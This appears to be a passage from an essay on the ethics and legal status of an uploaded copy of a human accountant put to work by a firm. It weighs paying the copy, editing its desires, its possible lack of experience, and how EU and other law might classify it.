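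### The copy is paid and free to leave

Paying the copy and letting it leave would keep it completely faithful to the original, but it would no longer be owned. The freedom to leave is hard to make real, because a copy that resigns may lose the computer it runs on, whereas an accountant who resigns loses a salary.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Uploads would be extremely vulnerable in this sense, because anyone with access to the computer running them could erase, alter or secretly copy them.

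Chomanski concludes that whether people may create uploads depends largely on the institutions that restrain those who run them. He imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child, with an implanted device that lets a man called Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child by remote control. Accepting the offer would be fine if Balthasar and everyone else could be trusted completely, but terrible if they were cruel. Chomanski prefers several competing institutions to one central authority, since an upload with many independent hosts to choose from would be less vulnerable to any one of them.

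That would be hard to arrange if every upload needed 20,000 chips. The copy would also struggle to cover its own costs. Shulman and Hanson both expect wages to equal the bare running cost, which would leave the copy nothing to save for a move. If running it cost $8,000 an hour, a wage of $200 an hour would cover only 2.5 per cent of that.

Somebody would have to guarantee the copy's upkeep before making it, perhaps with a fund to pay for storing it safely and running it occasionally. The firm would then be paying far more than usual for a worker with ordinary human demands.

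### Engineers edit the copy to be willing

Engineers might remove the copy's wish to go home at six, and it would then sincerely agree to stay. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers artificial servants who want to serve, enjoy it and could leave whenever they liked. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because their makers would have given them desires that suited the makers' own purposes.

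Bales's servants have never wanted anything else, whereas the accountant's copy would have had different wishes that the engineers overwrote. The copy is more like Beth, in an example that Bales takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is thriving in her own way but isn't as industrious as a graduate student called Ann, so the dean hypnotises Beth into having a psychology like Ann's. Beth now wants much the same things as Ann, but the dean imposed those desires on her, whereas Ann developed them herself.

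Schwitzgebel objects that willing servants lack self-respect. An extreme example is the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which cheerfully recommends parts of its own body to diners. A human dishwasher who takes orders all day may have chosen the job out of self-interest, but a servant designed always to put its owner first can't make that kind of choice. Schwitzgebel and Garza add in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that such beings should be free to explore values other than those their makers might impose.

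Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants. Someone who thinks only happiness matters has little reason to object to the editing, as long as it makes the copy happy and doesn't just stop it from complaining.

Small edits are also easier to defend. People take medication to cope with work, and a copy might reasonably ask for something similar to relieve boredom, especially if engineers could reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman don't think designing a mind's motivations is wrong in general, though they warn against engineering its consent. But the edit the firm wants most, removing the wish to leave, would also stop the copy from asking to have it reversed.

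Whether or not the editing is ethical, the edited copy is no longer faithful. A firm that needs a worker with made-to-order motives is paying a great deal to start from a human whose motives it then has to change.

### The copy lacks experience

If moral status requires experience and the copy has none, the firm may own it like any other computer. This is the only one of the five proposals that could give the firm both the accountant's abilities and full ownership of the copy.

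Even if a copy of an accountant's mind felt nothing, not everyone would accept a firm owning it and using it as a machine. Anyone who bases moral status on the ability to reason might say the copy has that status anyway. The bigger problem is that the firm couldn't find out whether the copy felt anything, since the copy would object to deletion in the accountant's words either way.

Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend against making artificial beings whose moral status is unclear. They also think artificial beings should provoke reactions that match their real status. They imagine a ship's passenger who sees a cute robot and a human stranger fall overboard, and saves the robot because it calls for help so convincingly. An upload that felt nothing but begged for its life would violate both recommendations.

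So giving a machine the benefit of the doubt can do harm, as Bryson also points out. But the firm would do far more harm by enslaving a thousand copies that it wrongly assumed had no feelings than by wasting money on the comfort of a copy that had none.

If a faithful copy suffered, it would show familiar human signs, so its suffering would be easier to recognize than that of a less humanlike AI. Engineers who edited it to stop complaining would remove some of the best evidence of how it felt.

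### What the law would call the copy

No court has had to classify an upload, so any account of how existing law would treat one is untested.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that may adapt after deployment. Under this definition, the system uses its input to infer, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments.

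The accountant's copy probably fits the Act's definition of an AI system. It runs on a machine and works out from a client's receipts how much tax the client owes. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt but doesn't have to, so even a frozen copy that couldn't learn would qualify. Engineers would have designed the emulation, though a lawyer for the copy might object that nobody designed the accountant's mind. The lawyer might also object that the Act's preamble mentions machine learning and logic-based methods but not brain scanning, but the preamble doesn't present its list as complete. It is much less clear when a patient whose brain surgeons replaced piece by piece would become an AI system.

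If the Act applied, the company supplying the copy would have to make sure that clients knew they were dealing with AI. The Act also bans most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work, but that ban protects only natural persons, so the firm could probably monitor the copy's simulated moods. The Act doesn't give AI systems the right to refuse work, but its definition of an AI system doesn't rule out that one could also be a person.

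Other laws make it difficult for an upload to be a legal person. They generally recognise two kinds of person, human beings and organisations such as companies. In Germany, a human being's legal capacity begins at birth, and an upload is not born. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, though no court has decided whether that includes an upload. British and American courts have refused to accept an AI system as the inventor on a patent because the inventor has to be human.

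Unlike that system, the copy could argue that it is the accountant, whom the law already recognises as a person. This argument would probably fail while the original accountant was alive to dispute it. If the scan had killed the accountant, a judge would have to weigh the death certificate against the testimony of a copy that remembered the accountant's whole life.

The copy's status as an employee also depends largely on whether it is a person. EU law generally treats a worker as a person who performs services under someone else's direction in return for pay. The copy could do this and still have no right to holidays or notice if it wasn't a person. A sympathetic human could set up a company to hold the copy's file and charge for its work, but the company would then own the copy.

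Under European data protection law, the scan would probably count as the accountant's personal data, so the accountant might be able to withdraw consent and demand its erasure. That would have helped Acevedo, who wanted every copy of his scan deleted. But the data might also be a second person, who would have no clear right to object to being erased. A destructive scan would generally end the accountant's right to erasure, because the EU's rules don't cover the data of the dead.

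Legislators could create a new status. Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposes a legal right to personhood for any artefact with three capacities:

- It can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication.
- It has a sense of being a self and cares about achieving its own plan for its life.
- It can live in a community with other persons, based at least on mutual self-interest.

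A faithful copy would pass the test as easily as the accountant would. A copy edited to care only about the firm's plans might fail the second requirement, so the test could give a firm a reason to edit its copies more heavily. A law based on the test would need to restrict that kind of editing.

Legal persons don't all need to have the same rights. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into a million people, collects a million unemployment payments, votes a million times and merges again. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to limit the political power of mass-produced copies even if each has the same moral status as a human. Such concerns could justify restricting a copy's vote without giving anyone the right to own the copy.

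Bryson and Pope Leo both worry that legal personhood for AI would let humans escape responsibility. Leo warned that people who suffer harm could be left facing "a faceless entity". A firm might like to blame its copy for a false audit, particularly if the copy had no money to pay damages. But employers are already liable for many of the mistakes their human employees make at work. The law could let the copy resign and still make the firm pay damages for the false audit.
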